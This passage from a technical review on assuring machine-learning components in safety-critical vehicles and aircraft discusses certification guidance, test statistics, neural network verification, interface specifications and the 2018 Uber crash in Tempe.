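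EASA released Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. This issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules or knowledge. EASA (2026) also extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. The concept paper is guidance issued before formal rules exist, so its wider scope does not mean that EASA has approved any such system.

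ED-324 was probably still unpublished in early October 2026. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming to publish it in June 2026, with a second SAE ballot planned for March 2026. The first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) had just invited more. In its annual report for 2025, EUROCAE (2026) lists the standard as under development. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, a paper from August 2026, still cites the consultation draft. EUROCAE's undated committee page, *WG-114*, gives the status as "Draft" and the target as 31 December 2026, but it may predate the August 2025 plan.

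Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA wanted the standard in time to support its rules, so the delay matters to the agency. If the standard is late, developers may have to comply with specifications before the industry has agreed on how to do so.

### Road vehicles and functional safety

Documents outside aviation set the boundary differently. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a specification for AI safety in road vehicles, covers dangerous behaviour of the whole vehicle caused by its AI elements. The causes include random hardware faults as well as inadequate outputs, so the car maker cannot treat the detector as only a file of parameters. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) describes ISO/PAS 8800 as covering safety over the entire life cycle of AI development and deployment. SAE's own document has no mandatory requirements and covers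 only verification and validation during development. A drop in the detector's performance two years after the car is sold would therefore be within the scope of ISO/PAS 8800 but not of SAE's document.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, sorts cases by what the AI does for safety and focuses less on which parts are grouped together. It covers AI that carries out a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against equipment under AI control, and AI that helps people design safety functions. The pedestrian detector belongs to the first group. A car with a learned planner and a conventional emergency brake as a backstop would belong to the second. A tool that helps programmers write the brake controller would belong to the third, even though no part of the tool is in the car. The constituent is better for allocating requirements because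 it identifies a part that a team can build and test, while the report's division is more useful for deciding how much depends on that part.

### Do the limits support the approach?

A sceptic could point out that the aviation limits exclude most of the hard cases. Supervised learning comes with labelled examples that engineers can compare the outputs with. If the parameters stay fixed, the model in service is the same one the engineers tested. And the cap at level C excludes functions whose acceptable error rate might be too low to measure.

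For large airliners, regulators usually expect a major failure less than once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one less than once in a billion. To show either rate with 95% confidence by testing alone, engineers need about three times that many hours without a failure. A hundred simulators running day and night would take about four months to complete the 300,000 hours for a major failure and more than 3,000 years to complete the three billion hours for a catastrophic one.

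Aviation engineers normally justify software by the rigour of its development. But SAE International and EUROCAE equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds, which makes error rates hard to avoid. EASA says it set its own cap because it has little operational experience with its guidance and does not yet have an anticipated way for developers to meet some objectives at the highest levels. It intends to revisit the limits as it gains experience.

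Some evidence suggests that the approach works within the limits. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA agreed with the company on how to show that the network complies with existing rules. The network got no exemptions for being only a component of a larger system. However, one of the three authors works for Collins, and the company deliberately chose an easy case, since the function is at level D and the pilot can ignore its advice. The network also replaces a conventional algorithm that needed too much computing, so the engineers presumably had a reference for the right answer, whereas nobody has such an algorithm for recognising pedestrians.

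So the limits mostly show where regulators expect the second premise to hold. They are weak evidence that it holds more widely, but they are not evidence that it fails above level C. The Collins network makes it credible that engineers can draw a usable boundary around a simple model and assign checkable requirements to it. For a system like the pedestrian detector, a much better test of the premise would be approval at level C of a vision system that has no older algorithm for comparison.

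## What the AI element is verified against, and with what evidence

A programmer can specify a sorting function by requiring that no item in the output is smaller than the one before it and that the output contains exactly the items in the input. These conditions determine the correct output for every possible list. A tester can run the function on a million random lists and check every result with a ten-line program.

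Nobody can write such conditions for "detect pedestrians". Software testers use the word "oracle" for whatever determines whether an output is right, and the oracle problem is the lack of one. An oracle for the detector would be a rule that locates the people in any image. If engineers could program that rule, they would install it in the car instead of training a model.

In practice, the oracle is a person who draws rectangles on images, so it covers only the images that somebody has labelled. The person also has to decide unclear cases, such as whether to mark a child in a pushchair or a pair of legs below a van door. Labelling instructions can settle these cases one at a time, but new ones keep appearing.

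Annotators also overlook people. Suppose the detector misses 15 of 3,000 labelled pedestrians, within the limit of 20. If the same images contain ten more people whom both the annotators and the detector missed, the true count is 25 misses out of 3,010, and the detector should have failed, but the test results would not show this. The scenario is realistic because a small, dark figure is probably hard for both to see.

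Ishikawa and Yoshioka (2019) asked 278 people who had worked on machine learning systems in practice what they saw as the essential difficulties and their causes. Pullum relies on this survey when naming the missing oracle as a difficulty. The survey can show what practitioners find hard, but not how often projects fail as a result. In *How does Machine Learning Change Software Development Practices?*, Wan, Xia and colleagues interviewed 14 people and collected 342 survey responses from 26 countries. They found that machine learning work differs significantly from other software work in requirements, design, testing and process. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), which concentrates on the car industry, lists specifying what a model should learn and designing test cases for it as separate challenges. Tools have improved since these surveys, but they still do not supply the missing oracle.

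### Requirements that engineers can check

Engineers can write requirements for how often the detector may be wrong in specified conditions, how much a specified disturbance may affect it, and what its data must contain. They can also set requirements for its confidence scores, which matter mainly because the tracker takes them as input.

Error rates are the most direct of these. The National Academies recommend much lower rates for scenarios where an error would do more harm, so a team might accept more misses in a car park than at a crossing on a fast road. But setting a limit for every scenario requires more test data. Suppose the team has 50 scenarios and wants to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% in each. The smallest possible test uses 300 pedestrians per scenario, or 15,000 in total, and allows no misses. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the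 limit, would pass one such test 74% of the time, but it would pass all 50 only about three times in ten million. If the team instead uses 3,000 pedestrians per scenario and allows 20 misses in each, the same detector would almost certainly pass all 50, but the team would have to label 150,000 pedestrians.

A robustness requirement for poor light might allow at most five additional misses among the 3,000 pedestrians when the images are dimmed by up to 20%. Engineers can check this easily because dimming an image does not move the people in it, so the old labels still apply. The requirement covers only the disturbances that someone thought to list. Models do much worse when an attacker computes the disturbance to cause an error. In 2025, the National Academies reported that researchers had not raised accuracy much above 70% on RobustBench, a standard benchmark for such attacks.

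Requirements on data specify how many training examples the team needs and how they must vary, for instance in lighting, clothing and distance. The National Academies suggest setting the number with a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the amount of training data. Suppose the detector misses 4% of pedestrians after training on 100,000 images, and each doubling of the data cuts the miss rate by 30%. Four doublings, to 1.6 million images, would bring the rate to 0.96%. The detector needs a lower rate to have a good chance of passing a test with a 1% limit. Two more doublings, to 6.4 million images, would bring it to 0.47%. At some point, adding a second sensor costs less than collecting more images.

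### Training examples as the specification

The National Academies treat the training examples as the specification of a learned component, and say this specification will always be incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Each image that reaches the model has 960 by 600 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 possible levels for each value, so the number of possible images has more than four million digits. Safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that the right output for an input between training examples lies between their labels. Some learning algorithms do not reliably interpolate this way.

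A set of examples is an unusual specification because a model can satisfy it perfectly just by memorising them. The examples can also be wrong, like any requirement. Suppose the labelling instructions never mentioned wheelchair users and the annotators left them out. A detector that ignores wheelchair users would match its training labels and pass its test, because annotators followed the same instructions when labelling the test images. Verification cannot find this mistake, so engineers have to validate the data as they would a written requirement.

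Data requirements can also add requirements to the rest of the system, as in the earlier example of a detector that needs more images of wet roads at night. Suppose the detector team wants 20,000 of these images from the car maker's test fleet. The camera produces about 207 megabytes of uncompressed images a second, or nearly 750 gigabytes an hour, so the cars cannot keep everything. The engineers decide that a car will save the ten seconds around any moment when the driver brakes hard and the detector has reported nobody. Each clip takes about two gigabytes before compression. The car now needs storage, a way to send the clips to the developers, and rules for handling pictures of strangers, none of which were in the original requirements for the brake.

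### Deriving the element's operational design domain

Error rates and data requirements both need a statement of the conditions they apply to. Engineers cannot reuse the whole system's statement unchanged for the AI element, because the element receives information about only part of the system's environment, and in a different form. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), works through the conversion.

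The example is PYCASX, a system that warns pilots of a coming collision and advises them how to avoid it. It is modeled on ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems that look up their advice in precalculated tables. The tables are hard to fit into the memory of certified aircraft computers, so PYCASX uses neural networks to compress them. One network gives vertical advice and another gives horizontal advice.

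The researchers took each condition for the whole system and decided whether it mattered to the network. They then converted the relevant ones into the quantities that the network deals with, and added conditions that come from the sensors or from the pilot. For the vertical network, some of the results were:

| Condition for the whole system | Condition for the vertical network | Reason |
|---|---|---|
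| Both aircraft fly between 10,000 and 66,000 feet | Relative altitude between −10,000 and 10,000 feet | Only the difference in height matters |
| Any latitude and longitude | None | Location does not affect a vertical conflict |
| No terrain or structures | None | Another system warns about the ground |
| Climb or descent of up to 5,000 feet a minute | The same | The data must cover this range |
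| Both aircraft use GPS | No GPS error | The researchers assume it, as GPS is usually accurate |
| A pilot on board or at a remote station | A reaction time of zero | The researchers assume it, following earlier work |

The limit of 10,000 feet comes from multiplying speed by time. The network considers conflicts up to 60 seconds ahead, and two aircraft each moving vertically towards the other at 5,000 feet a minute close 10,000 feet in that time. The horizontal network's largest distance, 122,000 feet, fits the same reasoning, since it is about the 20 nautical miles that two aircraft close in a minute when each flies towards the other at 600 knots.

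The zeros in the last two rows are more doubtful. Two aircraft closing at 10,000 feet a minute lose another 833 feet of separation if the pilot takes five seconds to respond. Writing the assumption down at least lets a system engineer notice and challenge it.

EASA also expects developers to record the distribution of each quantity, meaning how often each value occurs, because an estimated error rate holds only for data with the same distribution. The researchers recorded distributions only for constants and left the rest until someone has collected the data. Their domain specifies which climb rates the network must handle but not how common they are, so a developer could test the network across the whole range and still not know its error rate in service.

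The domain for the horizontal network has 16 attributes. An earlier domain for the same kind of system, from the research consortium MLEAP, has six ranges and no distributions. It does not specify the type of aircraft, for example, so the training data could include helicopters. The longer list is an improvement, but nobody can prove it is complete, and the researchers rely on experts to review it. Their table format also cannot express conditions that depend on one another, such as a speed limit that applies only under certain flight rules.

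For the pedestrian detector, the engineers convert metres to pixels. If a leg 12 centimetres wide covers three pixels at 40 metres, each pixel covers four centimetres at that distance. A child one metre tall is then 25 pixels high in the camera's image and about 12 after resizing. The detector's domain, training images and test images all have to include people that small. If no detector can recognise a child only 12 pixels high, the engineers have to return to the system level and ask for a better camera or a lower speed. Other conditions, such as rain, cannot be converted to pixels, so the team has to record them when it collects the images.

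Unlike the detector, PYCASX also has an oracle, because its tables contain the right answer for every entry. Engineers can therefore compare the network with the tables and separately store the entries that the network gets wrong. This arrangement, called a Safety Net, makes the compression exact.

### How many encounters a test needs

Suppose the car maker allows the system to fail to brake in 10 of every 100,000 encounters with a pedestrian, and the brakes fail in 1. If the tracker and planner contribute almost nothing, detection can fail in up to 9. The engineers can subtract because the probabilities are small and either kind of failure is enough to prevent braking.

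An encounter lasts for many images, so a miss in one image need not count as a failure. How misses add up to a failed encounter depends on whether they occur in consecutive images.

To verify the limit, the engineers could run the detector on recorded encounters and accept it only if it never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent encounters without a failure is

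(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

The engineers want this chance to be no more than 5% for a detector at the limit, which gives

n = ln(20) / p = 3.00 / 0.00009 ≈ 33,300

After 33,300 encounters without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 9 in 100,000 encounters. Running that many encounters on a test track, at ten minutes each, would take 231 days of driving around the clock, so recordings of ordinary traffic are more practical.

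A zero-failure test also rejects many good detectors. One with a true rate of 0.9 in 100,000, ten times better than the limit, has a 26% chance of failing at least once. The engineers can reduce this risk by allowing a failure or two in a longer test:

| Failures allowed | Encounters needed | Chance that a detector ten times better than the limit passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33,300 | 74% |
| 1 | 52,700 | 92% |
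| 2 | 70,000 | 97% |

Testers have to choose the number of allowed failures before the test starts. If the detector fails, they cannot add the failed encounters to the training data, retrain it, and repeat the test on the same recordings. The retrained detector has to be tested on new encounters, because it has already been trained on some of the old ones.

### Independence and representativeness

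The formula assumes that the encounters are independent. Suppose the 33,300 encounters come from 333 drives, with 100 on each. The encounters on one drive share the same weather, streets and dirt on the lens. In the worst case, the detector either handles every encounter on a drive or fails on all of them, so the engineers have only 333 independent observations. They can then claim only that the failure rate is below 0.9%, a bound 100 times higher than the one they wanted. The effective number of observations usually lies between 333 and 33,300. To find it, the engineers would have to estimate how strongly outcomes on the same drive are correlated, and with no failures in the data they have little to estimate that from.

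The encounters must also resemble those the car will meet. Suppose the team recorded everything between April and October, while 2% of real encounters happen in snow. If the detector fails in 5% of these, snow alone causes one failure in 1,000 encounters, about 11 times the limit. The detector could pass the test with no failures, and ten times as many recordings from the same months would make the engineers more confident that it meets the limit, even though it doesn't.

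A simulator could produce thousands of snowy encounters, but the claim would then depend on how closely the simulated snow resembles real snow. The National Academies list this mismatch, called sim-to-real shift, among the reasons a model can perform worse in service than in development. Separate teams that specify and collect their own test data may catch some omissions. Engineers can't use either simulation or separate teams to quantify how unrepresentative their data are, and the 95% does not include that uncertainty.

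A rate of one failure in a billion hours is impractical to demonstrate, even with perfect data and a large fleet. A fleet of a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would need more than eight years to complete the three billion failure-free hours. The car maker could not change the detector during that time, and the cars would already be on public roads, so the evidence would come long after the decision it was meant to support.

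Engineers can therefore allocate a checkable requirement to the element when the limit is around 9 in 100,000, although checking it is expensive and the result holds only for conditions that the test data represent. For a limit near one in a billion, they would need another kind of evidence, and mathematical proof is an obvious candidate.

### How a proof about a network works

A formal proof covers every input in a stated region, not only the inputs that somebody tested. Engineers write the property to be proved as a region of inputs and a condition that the output must meet for every input in that region. A program called a solver then looks for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output breaks the condition. If the solver shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property.

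The difficulty comes from the bends in the network. Many networks use a function called a ReLU, max(0, z), which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Consider a tiny network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two ReLUs:

a = max(0, 2x − 1)

b = max(0, 1 − 2x)

y = a + b

Suppose the engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1. Neither a nor b can exceed 1, but adding these bounds shows only that y is at most 2. The solver therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0.5, then b is zero and y = 2x − 1, which is at most 1. If x is below 0.5, then a is zero and y = 1 − 2x, which is also at most 1. The property holds in both cases, so the solver has proved it.

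Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰, which no computer could check one by one.

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced an algorithm that avoids most of the splitting and extends the simplex method, a standard technique for solving systems of linear constraints. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the algorithm temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent, repairs the inconsistencies as it goes, and splits a ReLU into two cases only when it has to.

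*Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) reports that Reluplex was used to verify safety properties of a prototype of ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. One such property might be that a network never advises "no turn needed" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. The prototype had 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, five inputs that describe the two aircraft and five outputs that score the possible advisories. The paper also reports that Reluplex could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

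### What solvers can do now

Solvers have improved a great deal since then. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) ran 13 tools on rented cloud computers of equal cost, with each team choosing the type that suited its tool. One set of 186 problems used the ACAS Xu networks, testing four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each. Each tool had 116 seconds per problem. Three tools solved all 186, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 47, about a quarter of the total. A counterexample shows that the network violates the property, which is useful for an engineer to know before installing it.

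In the main track, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems. These included all 18 for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of the 18 let only one pixel vary. The National Academies wrote in 2025 that such methods do not scale to large, deep networks, a claim that now looks slightly too strong. But size is only part of the difficulty. The organisers chose a set of 60 problems about much smaller networks, partly because α,β-CROWN had failed on them before, and the best tool solved 38.

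The solvers can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the tool in fourth place and one for the winner. They would eventually like every tool to produce a proof that another program can check. Many solvers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. An engineer who proved a property of the pedestrian detector on the development servers would have to prove it again for the converted model, because the car's processor stores each parameter as one of 255 values.

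### Small pixel changes and pedestrians

For image networks, most of the properties in the competition concern small changes to pixels. The engineers take one image x and a small number ε, and try to prove that the network gives the same answer for every image x′ that satisfies

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Typical values of ε are between 1 and 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Suppose a pedestrian's dark coat has a pixel value of 40 and the pale wall behind her has a value of 200. If she moves one pixel to the left, the pixels along the edge of her coat change by 160. The new image is far outside the region, so the proof does not cover it, let alone an image of another person on another street.

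The robustness property also does not require the detector's answer to be correct. A detector that never reports a person gives the same answer for every image, so a solver would immediately prove it robust. To rule out such a detector, engineers have to start from an image where the detector's answer matches the label, so the verification again depends on a human annotator and a finite set of images.

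Even this limited property is hard to achieve without losing accuracy. Researchers measure certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a solver has proved robustness. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, one of the networks that Ladner and colleagues describe classifies 84% of images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66% for changes of up to 2 in 255. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 in 255, has a certified accuracy of 35% and classifies only 57% of images correctly, which would be too few for a pedestrian detector in a car.

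The results for traffic signs are worse. The organisers used three networks that recognise between 82% and 96% of German signs, and 45 problems in which each pixel value could change by between 1 and 15. No tool proved any property, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 cases, so accuracy on ordinary test images is evidently a poor guide to robustness.

Some of the problems describe changes in more meaningful terms. In one set, the property covers movements of a camera in a room, though only of around a hundredth of a millimetre, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100. Another set is closer to the emergency brake case. A trained generator produces pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance, a second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the solver tries to prove that the two distances agree. The best tools proved 8 of these 21 properties, refuted 12 and left one open. Such a proof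 covers every picture the generator can produce within the chosen range. Engineers still have to check empirically whether those pictures include everything a real camera would record, which again raises the question of whether their data are representative.

Proofs are more useful when the inputs are a few measured quantities, as in ACAS Xu, because engineers can then state the property in physical terms. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that predict the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. Its 62 problems included checking whether the prediction moves in the right direction as the readings change, and several tools solved them all, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. If the car maker replaced the conventional planner with a learned one, the new planner's inputs would be distances and speeds. Engineers could then try to prove that it always brakes for a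 person less than ten metres ahead, assuming the detector has found the person.

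## What must be verified at the interfaces

Even if engineers prove that a learned planner always brakes for a person less than ten metres ahead, the car may brake too late if the tracker measures that distance from the wrong point. The planner relies on the tracker for distances, the tracker relies on the detector for rectangles, and the detector relies on the camera for images. Engineers can check much about these interfaces as they would in any car, but a trained model adds assumptions that they usually don't write down and that take more work to test.

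### From the road to the detector

At the scene interface, between the road and the camera, engineers can specify the camera but cannot require the road to be lit, so they find out when the camera stops delivering usable images. They film dummies at falling light levels and with increasing amounts of dirt on the lens, and record when the detector misses more than its requirement allows. The car then needs a way to recognise those conditions, such as a light sensor.

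Most entries at the image interface, between the camera and the detector, are ordinary. The camera might send each pixel's colour values in the order red, green, blue while the detector's software reads them as blue, green, red, so that a red coat reaches the model as a blue one. The detector would probably still find most people by their shape, so the only symptom might be a slightly higher miss rate, which the team could blame on difficult images. Engineers can find the mistake in minutes by pointing the camera at a chart of known colours and comparing the values that arrive with the correct ones. The same chart shows whether both sides use the same scale, which matters because many models expect values from 0 to 1 and cameras usually send values from 0 to 255.

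Engineers must test timing separately, because some cameras halve their frame rate in the dark to collect more light. Suppose the tracker waits for six images before it confirms a person. At 30 images a second, the sixth arrives 0.17 seconds after the first. At 15 a second, it arrives after 0.33 seconds, which exceeds the tracker's allowance of 0.30 seconds although the tracker has not changed. Engineers therefore log the gaps between images both day and night. They also film a light that flashes at known times to check the time stamps, because an error of 0.05 seconds at 50 km/h shifts every distance by 0.7 metres.

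The camera's angle matters because the tracker calculates a person's distance from how far below the horizon their feet appear. With a camera 1.3 metres above the road, the feet of someone 25 metres away are 3.0 degrees below the horizon. If the camera points 0.3 degrees further down than the angle set in the software, the tracker places the feet at 2.7 degrees and calculates a distance of 27.8 metres. Engineers check the angle with targets at surveyed distances, and repeat the check after anyone replaces the windscreen.

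All of these checks can succeed while the images look nothing like the ones in the training data. An interface control document has no usual entry for how often each kind of image occurs. Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya (2021), in *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems*, suggest recording the distribution of the training data and comparing operational data with it by a chi-square test. Suppose 10% of the training images are dark, 20% are dim and 70% are bright. The engineers take one image from each of 1,000 drives and find 180 dark, 220 dim and 600 bright. The test adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected count:

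80²/100 + 20²/200 + 100²/700 = 80.3

If the drives followed the training distribution, the total would exceed 6.0 only 5% of the time, so the car clearly drives in the dark more than the training data assumed. The engineers still have to check the detector's miss rate in the dark to find out whether this matters. A low total would be only weak evidence that the drives match the training data, because a city full of electric scooters could have the expected mix of light and dark. The engineers would notice that difference only if they had thought to count scooters. A runtime monitor can look for unfamiliar images while the car is driving, but it is a separate function with errors of its own.

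### The meaning of a rectangle

The detection interface passes rectangles labelled "pedestrian" from the detector to the tracker. The two teams have to agree on what the label covers. If the detector team includes people on scooters and the tracker team assumes that pedestrians never exceed 3 metres a second, the tracker may reject a fast scooter rider as an error. In practice, the label's meaning depends on the labelling instructions, so they belong in the interface specification, although the tracker team may never have seen them. Some AI elements return free text, which is harder to define than a short list of labels.

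The detector and tracker must also use the same definition of the rectangle's edges. Suppose a child stands 15 metres from the camera behind a low wall that hides everything below 80 centimetres. Annotators might draw the rectangle around only the visible part of the child, or around the whole body by estimating where the feet are. If they draw only the visible part, the detector learns to do the same, and the bottom of its rectangle lies at the top of the wall. The tracker treats this edge as the child's feet. With the camera 1.3 metres above the ground and the edge only 0.5 metres below the camera, it calculates a distance of 39 metres (1.3 × 15 / 0.5). Testing each component separately could miss this fault, because the detector matches its labels and the tracker's geometry is correct for anyone whose feet are visible. A single test run with a dummy behind a barrier at a surveyed distance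 would expose it.

### Confidence by day and by night

The tracker also uses the confidence attached to each rectangle. To check calibration, engineers collect the rectangles with a given confidence and count how many contain a real person. Suppose they do this for three levels of confidence and obtain these results:

| Stated confidence | Right by day | Right by night | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
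| 0.9 | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 1,040 of 1,200 (87%) |
| 0.7 | 284 of 400 (71%) | 75 of 150 (50%) | 359 of 550 (65%) |
| 0.5 | 147 of 300 (49%) | 45 of 150 (30%) | 192 of 450 (43%) |

A common summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gap between stated and observed values, weighted by the number of rectangles n at each level:

ECE = Σ (n / N) · |share right − stated confidence|

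N is the total number of rectangles. The error is 0.004 by day, 0.20 by night and 0.045 overall. This detector would meet a specification that allowed an overall error of 0.05, even though its confidences are badly wrong at night.

Suppose the tracker confirms a person once it has two rectangles, each with a confidence of 0.9, and its programmers assumed that the errors are independent. They would expect both rectangles to be wrong 1% of the time. At night, the same calculation gives 9%, and the real figure could approach 30% because a shadow that resembles a person in one image usually still does in the next. The car would brake for shadows far more often than the programmers predicted.

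Engineers can often correct the confidences without retraining the model, for example by converting 0.9 to 0.7 whenever a light sensor detects darkness. The limit on misses is still necessary, because calibration concerns only the rectangles that the detector returns, so a detector could miss half of all pedestrians and still be perfectly calibrated.

### Late, empty and inconsistent results

The detector team has shown that the slowest of 10,000 responses took 0.087 seconds, or 0.093 with resizing. The timing test has to include crowds because these times may depend on what is in the images. The post-processing program merges overlapping rectangles, and a simple version compares every pair. A quiet street might leave it 100 rectangles, or 4,950 pairs, and a crowd outside a stadium 1,000 rectangles, or 499,500 pairs.

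Since a new image arrives every 0.033 seconds, the detector must work on about three images at once. If a crowded image takes 0.095 seconds and the next takes 0.060, the second image's result arrives 0.002 seconds before the first's. A tracker that relied on the order of arrival would calculate that people who were walking forwards had briefly moved backwards. The specification can require the detector to return results in order or the tracker to sort them by time stamp, and engineers can test either requirement by delaying selected results.

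The detector returns an empty list of rectangles when the road is clear, but it might also return one when glare from a low sun makes the image unusable. Confidences can't distinguish the two cases, because each confidence belongs to a rectangle. The detector needs a separate status signal so that the planner can tell an empty road from an unusable image and warn the driver that automatic braking is unavailable. Engineers test the signal by covering the lens, shining a lamp into it and unplugging the camera.

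If the car maker adds a second label, for cyclists, the model might label someone pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian in one image and a cyclist in the next. The tracker can treat them as one person with an uncertain label or as two people who each appeared for a thirtieth of a second. Programmers who tested the tracker with steady labels might never have deliberately chosen between the two.

### From the tracker to the driver

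The track and brake interfaces connect conventional programs, so the usual tests work. Engineers can place a target ten metres in front of the bumper and check that its track is also at ten metres, which would reveal the two-metre disagreement described earlier. At the brake interface, a request stands until the next one replaces it, so engineers should test what happens when the planner stops while a request is in effect. If the last request was for no braking, the car will not brake, so the brake controller needs a time limit after which it reports that the planner has stopped responding.

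The driver interface is harder to test because its assumptions are about people. The system assumes that a driver who floors the accelerator means to override the brake, but some drivers press the accelerator by mistake when they panic. Engineers can estimate how often this happens by surprising volunteers in a simulator. Warnings depend on how quickly drivers react. According to research cited in a crash analysis that Cruise (2024) published, drivers take about 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. The emergency brake must act in less than one second, so a warning can support automatic braking but can't replace it.

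### The supply of data

Developers also receive data through an interface, although that interface doesn't run in the car. The test fleet compresses its images before sending them. If the compression discards fine detail, the model learns from slightly blurred images but later receives sharp ones from the camera. Engineers can measure the effect by running the detector on compressed and uncompressed images of the same scenes. They can also have two groups of annotators label the same 500 images. Frequent disagreement about, say, children in pushchairs would mean that the tracker receives a label with no consistent meaning.

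### A specimen specification

The detector's two main interfaces might have a specification like this one. The conventional entries could appear in one for any camera system, and the others are there because the detector contains a trained model.

| Kind | Entry | What both sides agree | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Image format | 1,920 by 1,200 pixels; red, green, blue; 0 to 255 | Colour chart |
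| Conventional | Image timing | 30 a second by day and night; time stamps within 0.005 seconds | Flashing light |
| Conventional | Camera angle | Within 0.1 degrees of the stored value | Surveyed targets |
| Conventional | Response time | At most 0.10 seconds, in order of capture | Crowds and artificial delays |
| Conventional | Status | Valid, degraded or failed | Covered lens, unplugged camera |
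| Learned | Input conditions | Stated ranges and distributions of light, weather and pedestrian size | Comparison with fleet images |
| Learned | Label | Version of the labelling instructions; includes people pushing bicycles | Labelled borderline cases |
| Learned | Rectangle | Whole body, including hidden parts | Dummy behind a barrier |
| Learned | Confidence | Within 0.05 of the observed frequency, separately by day and by night | Count of correct rectangles |
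| Learned | Errors | Miss rate, and how many misses occur in a row | Recorded encounters |
| Learned | Label changes | The tracker keeps a person's past positions | Replay with altered labels |
| Learned | Versions | Identifiers of the model and its training data | Comparison with the build record |

The learned entries require work from the teams on both sides of an interface. For example, the detector team has to report how misses cluster, and the tracker team has to show that its program can tolerate such clusters. Engineers can also turn the entries into contracts, which formally pair what a part assumes with what it guarantees.

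### What teams fail to tell each other

Lewis and colleagues, all at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, studied what happens when teams don't share this kind of information. They define a mismatch as a problem that arises because someone makes a wrong assumption about part of a machine learning system, and that shared information would have prevented. They interviewed 20 practitioners between November 2019 and July 2020. Two researchers independently judged whether each episode qualified, and a third helped settle disagreements. They found 140 mismatches, which involved 232 pieces of missing information:

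| Subject of the missing information | Share of the 232 | Most common gap within the category |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 36% | Test cases and data; specifications (17% each) |
| Operational environment | 16% | Logs, metrics and user feedback (54%) |
| Task and purpose | 15% | Business goals (29%) |
| Raw data | 10% | How, when and where someone collected it (48%) |
| Development environment | 9% | Languages, tools and libraries (45%) |
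| Operational data | 8% | Statistics for comparison with the training data (37%) |
| Training data | 6% | How someone prepared it (62%) |

Lewis and colleagues find the first row unsurprising, since the trained model is the main thing data scientists hand to software engineers. Some software engineers also received test data, but it gave exact expected outputs and left out faulty or unfamiliar inputs. A usable integration test for the pedestrian detector would accept any rectangle within a few pixels of the reference, because the converted model rounds its numbers differently. It would also include a black image and a damaged one.

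Another interviewee, from operations, described prototypes that received data through a large, complicated pipeline. The deployed system took its data straight from the sensors, so someone had to rebuild the pipeline on board, with many chances to get it wrong.

Lewis and colleagues then surveyed 31 people, 15 of whom they had already interviewed. All 31 rated the format and meaning of operational data as important or very important to share, although only three of the 232 gaps concerned it. The researchers suggest that teams often know this data well already. The version of the training data ranked last. Twelve of 16 data scientists thought it important, but only 5 of 10 software engineers did. This surprised the researchers, because a team needs to know exactly which data a model was trained on to diagnose or retrain it.

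The counts are a useful checklist but weak evidence of how common each problem is. The interviewees were existing contacts of the researchers, most were data scientists, and the study excluded problems that sharing information could not solve. The interviews are also six years old, and tools for recording data and model versions have since become more common. Still, only about seven gaps concerned the statistics of operational data, even though the survey respondents rated these highly. Teams may rarely have this problem, or they may not notice it because nothing visibly breaks.

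### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The car was travelling at about 72 km/h when its radar first detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact.

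The software combined data from radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", then predicted its path from its past positions and the typical goal for its class. A vehicle's typical goal was to continue along its lane. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it ignored the object's past positions and began the prediction again.

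| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
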